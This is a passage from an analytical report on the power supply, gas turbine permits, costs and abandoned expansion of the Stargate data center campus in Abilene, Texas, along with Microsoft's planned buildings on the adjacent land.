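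The permitted emissions are also high enough to allow heavy use. The turbines and diesel generators are allowed to emit more than 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight. That is about what ten turbines of this type would emit running at full power all year. Crusoe told Floodlight that it would use the turbines only for backup.

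The permit allows Crusoe to run the plant constantly. This is weak evidence against Crusoe's statement, because companies have good reason to request more hours than they expect to need.

The best evidence of the turbines' use is a thermal image that Floodlight took in late March 2026, which shows one of the ten running. Floodlight does not say whether the other nine were idle. If they were, the grid was probably supplying most of the power, since one turbine produces at most 38 megawatts and the first two buildings, both fully operational by then, need about 250 megawatts at full load. In that case, the turbine may have been running only as a test. The turbines may also have been used more heavily at other times, which a single image would not show.

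Heavier use of the turbines is most likely in the winter of 2025–26. The older substation's 200 megawatts are slightly less than the IT load of the first two buildings, not counting cooling. Unless the 2024 enlargement raised that capacity, the turbines would have had to supply the rest once both buildings were full, until the larger substation came on. Cleanview suggests a similar sequence, with the turbines first powering training runs and later serving as backup.

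The plant's layout would suit either role. In the site drawing, one group of five turbines feeds Building 1 and the other feeds Building 2. The groups can produce 170 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI estimates a building's peak demand at 147 megawatts. The plant could therefore run the first two buildings without the grid, but it could meet less than a third of the whole campus's peak demand.

Diesel generators add fairly little to the campus's own power supply. TCEQ's *Federal Operating Permit*, a draft of the permit that Crusoe applied for, lists 62 emergency generators totaling about 170 megawatts. If the grid failed, the campus could generate at most 530 megawatts, under half of its peak demand, and OpenAI would have to stop much of its computing. According to the draft, electricity from the turbines is not sold to a utility.

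A later application is more consistent with using the turbines as backup. In TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, the permit holder asks to run each of the five smaller turbines on diesel for up to 200 hours a year, which would keep them running if the gas supply failed, as it might in a severe freeze. But the permit holder also asks to be able to run them on gas for the rest of the year.

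The plant is probably a backup supply that Crusoe is allowed to use as a regular one. Its running hours would show how Crusoe uses it, and the draft permit requires the operator to keep records that may include those hours.

### When Crusoe applied for the permit

Cleanview dates the permit application to January 2025 in its profile of the site, but to five months before Stargate's announcement, or about August 2024, in its article on Stargate's delays. The article says the permit was approved six days after the application.

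The state's record dates the application for the federal operating permit to January 23, 2025, two days after the White House launch. The earlier date probably belongs to a different filing. Crusoe also needed a "standard permit" to build the turbines. TCEQ lists its issuance date as January 22, 2025, but that may be the date of a revision. Floodlight says the developers secured their first permits in 2024, and crews began clearing land for the turbines that December.

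Standard permits require no public notice or environmental study, so a six-day approval is plausible. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Floodlight that Crusoe should have put all its turbines, including those it requested later, into one application. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality replied that it issues only permits that comply with the rules.

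### Turbines that may be meant for other sites

Crusoe has ordered many more turbines than it has installed at Abilene. It bought 10 from GE Vernova in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025, with a combined capacity of nearly a gigawatt. Only five of them are in the 360-megawatt plant.

Crusoe did not say where the others would go. Cleanview suspects that most or all of them are for Stargate, because the 29 turbines and the five from Solar Turbines add up to about 1.2 gigawatts, the planned capacity of the campus. The match could easily be a coincidence, since the campus already has a grid connection of that size and Crusoe had more than 10 gigawatts of other projects in development in March 2025.

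Floodlight reports that Crusoe has applied for 41 more turbines and 18 more diesel generators at Abilene. In its summary of the application, TCEQ says only that the equipment would supply "data center buildings" on the site. These are probably the two buildings that Crusoe is putting up next door for Microsoft, since Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* cites an air permit application with blueprints of them.

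Further confusion comes from a separate venture that Crusoe and the investment firm Engine No. 1 formed in 2025 to secure 4.5 gigawatts of gas power. Data Center Frontier's *Crusoe Adds 4.5 GW Natural Gas to Fuel AI* describes the venture alongside the Abilene expansion but does not link its seven far larger turbines to Abilene.

### Did on-site power make Stargate slower and more expensive?

Cleanview calls it a gamble for OpenAI's partners to build their own power plants, one that could still pay off but has so far been expensive and slower than expected. The partners wanted to avoid waiting years for a grid connection, but their later buildings fell behind schedule anyway. Meanwhile, Amazon's grid-supplied site for Anthropic in Indiana passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026. "Ultimately grid power, not jet engines, delivered the first gigawatt data center", Cleanview writes. (Crusoe's GE turbines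 are adapted from aircraft engines.)

Amazon's lead over Abilene in reaching 1 gigawatt of facility power is more than half a year. At Epoch AI's figure of 147 megawatts per building, Abilene passes 1 gigawatt only with its seventh building, in autumn 2026 at the earliest. These dates are approximate, and Epoch AI warns that a site may already be well past 1 gigawatt when the evidence first shows it there, but an error of a few weeks would not close the gap.

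It is much less clear that on-site power caused the gap. Abilene's grid connection is large enough for the whole campus, so the site isn't a good example of a data center that avoided the grid. The gas plant was also ready months before most of the later buildings.

Buildings 5 to 8 were still missing most of their chillers in January 2026. More electricity would not have helped, because the buildings couldn't yet cool their computers.

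Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March but were not full until around the start of July. Fitting out and testing the halls probably caused the delay. A lack of power is a more plausible explanation for these two buildings, since the larger substation may not have been live in the spring. But Crusoe could have run the first two buildings on gas, which its permit allowed, and sent their grid power to the next two, though the wiring may not have allowed this.

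There is little sign of a chip shortage either. Oracle supplied few GPUs over the winter, when it had almost no finished halls to put them in, and far more once the halls were ready.

Cleanview bases its cost argument on a figure from Lochmiller, Crusoe's chief executive, who told Stanford students that the company's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including their gas plants. A typical data center building costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt without chips, according to Cleanview, and one of Amazon's partners plans to spend less than half as much per gigawatt as Crusoe on a grid-connected project in Texas. Cleanview gives no cost for the Indiana site, which is a separate project.

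Part of the difference may come from which power is counted. The joint venture behind Abilene has $15 billion for eight buildings, which is $18.2 billion per gigawatt of IT power but $12.5 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Lochmiller's figure is close to the one for IT power. If the cheaper projects are measured by facility power, Crusoe's premium is much smaller than it looks.

Gas plants also cost too little to account for a gap of $8 billion or more. Even at $3 billion per gigawatt, which is a high price, a gas plant big enough to power an entire data center would account for less than half of the gap. Abilene's plant meets less than a third of the campus's power needs. Building quickly, with crews working day and night, probably added to the cost.

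### The expansion that OpenAI and Oracle dropped

On March 6, 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Oracle had given up plans to enlarge the campus from 1.2 to about 2 gigawatts. They had been negotiating a lease for the extra capacity but never completed it, according to Tom's Hardware. Crews had been clearing the land since November 2025.

Tom's Hardware gives the size of the expansion as 600 megawatts, which would bring the site to only 1.8 gigawatts. The 600 megawatts may be IT power alone. If so, at the ratio of IT to total power that Crusoe now plans for the same land, the expansion would need about 800 megawatts in total, bringing the site to 2 gigawatts.

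The press reported several reasons for the decision:

- **Financing.** Negotiations over the money failed. Oracle was reportedly carrying more than $100 billion in debt for its Stargate commitments.
- **Demand.** OpenAI had changed its forecasts of how much computing it would need, according to TechRadar's summary of Bloomberg.
- **Power timing.** The Information called this the "real reason". The expansion would not have electricity for about a year, by which time Nvidia would be selling its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin.
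- **Reliability.** The winter outage had strained relations with Crusoe.

Sachin Katti, who is in charge of expanding OpenAI's computing capacity, wrote that the company had considered a larger Abilene campus but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". His explanation is consistent with all four reasons, and with the fact that OpenAI's wider agreement with Oracle for 4.5 gigawatts stayed in place, with other sites in Michigan and Wisconsin.

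The timing of the power supply is the best-supported explanation for the abandoned expansion, because Crusoe now expects to energize the first building on the expansion site in mid-2027, even later than The Information reported. The argument that OpenAI would have been paying for outdated hardware is weaker than Tom's Hardware suggests, because a building that opens in 2027 can hold that year's chips. Epoch AI expects Microsoft to install Rubin chips there.

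Financing is also a plausible explanation, since a richer tenant took the site within three weeks. Reliability was probably a minor factor, because the outage did not deter Microsoft, and OpenAI kept adding computers in the existing buildings.

### Microsoft's two buildings

Bloomberg reported that Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to secure the land and then approached Meta about leasing it, to keep out chips from its rival AMD. Meta did not lease it, and on March 27 Crusoe announced a 900-megawatt campus there for Microsoft.

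The campus will have two buildings, each designed for 336 megawatts of IT power, more than three times as much as each of the existing eight. State filings list completion dates of September 17 and November 11, 2027, a few months after the first building is due to have power.

The 1.2 gigawatts promised for Stargate always referred to the eight buildings that Crusoe announced in March 2025, so losing the expansion did not reduce that figure. Oracle kept filling those buildings after the expansion fell through, and OpenAI lost only the option of a larger site. Headlines that called the Stargate data center "canceled" were wrong because only the addition was dropped, not the existing campus.

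If Crusoe finishes both projects, the site will have ten adjacent buildings with a combined capacity of about 2.1 gigawatts, eight for OpenAI and two for Microsoft. Microsoft's buildings are to have a dedicated 900-megawatt gas plant with batteries that could supply all their power, so Cleanview's warning about on-site power applies better to them than to Stargate. The 41 additional turbines need a major air permit, which requires an environmental review and public comment, and the application was still pending when Floodlight published its investigation. Kathryn Guerra, a former TCEQ employee now at the watchdog group Public Citizen, told Floodlight that approval was "a foregone conclusion".
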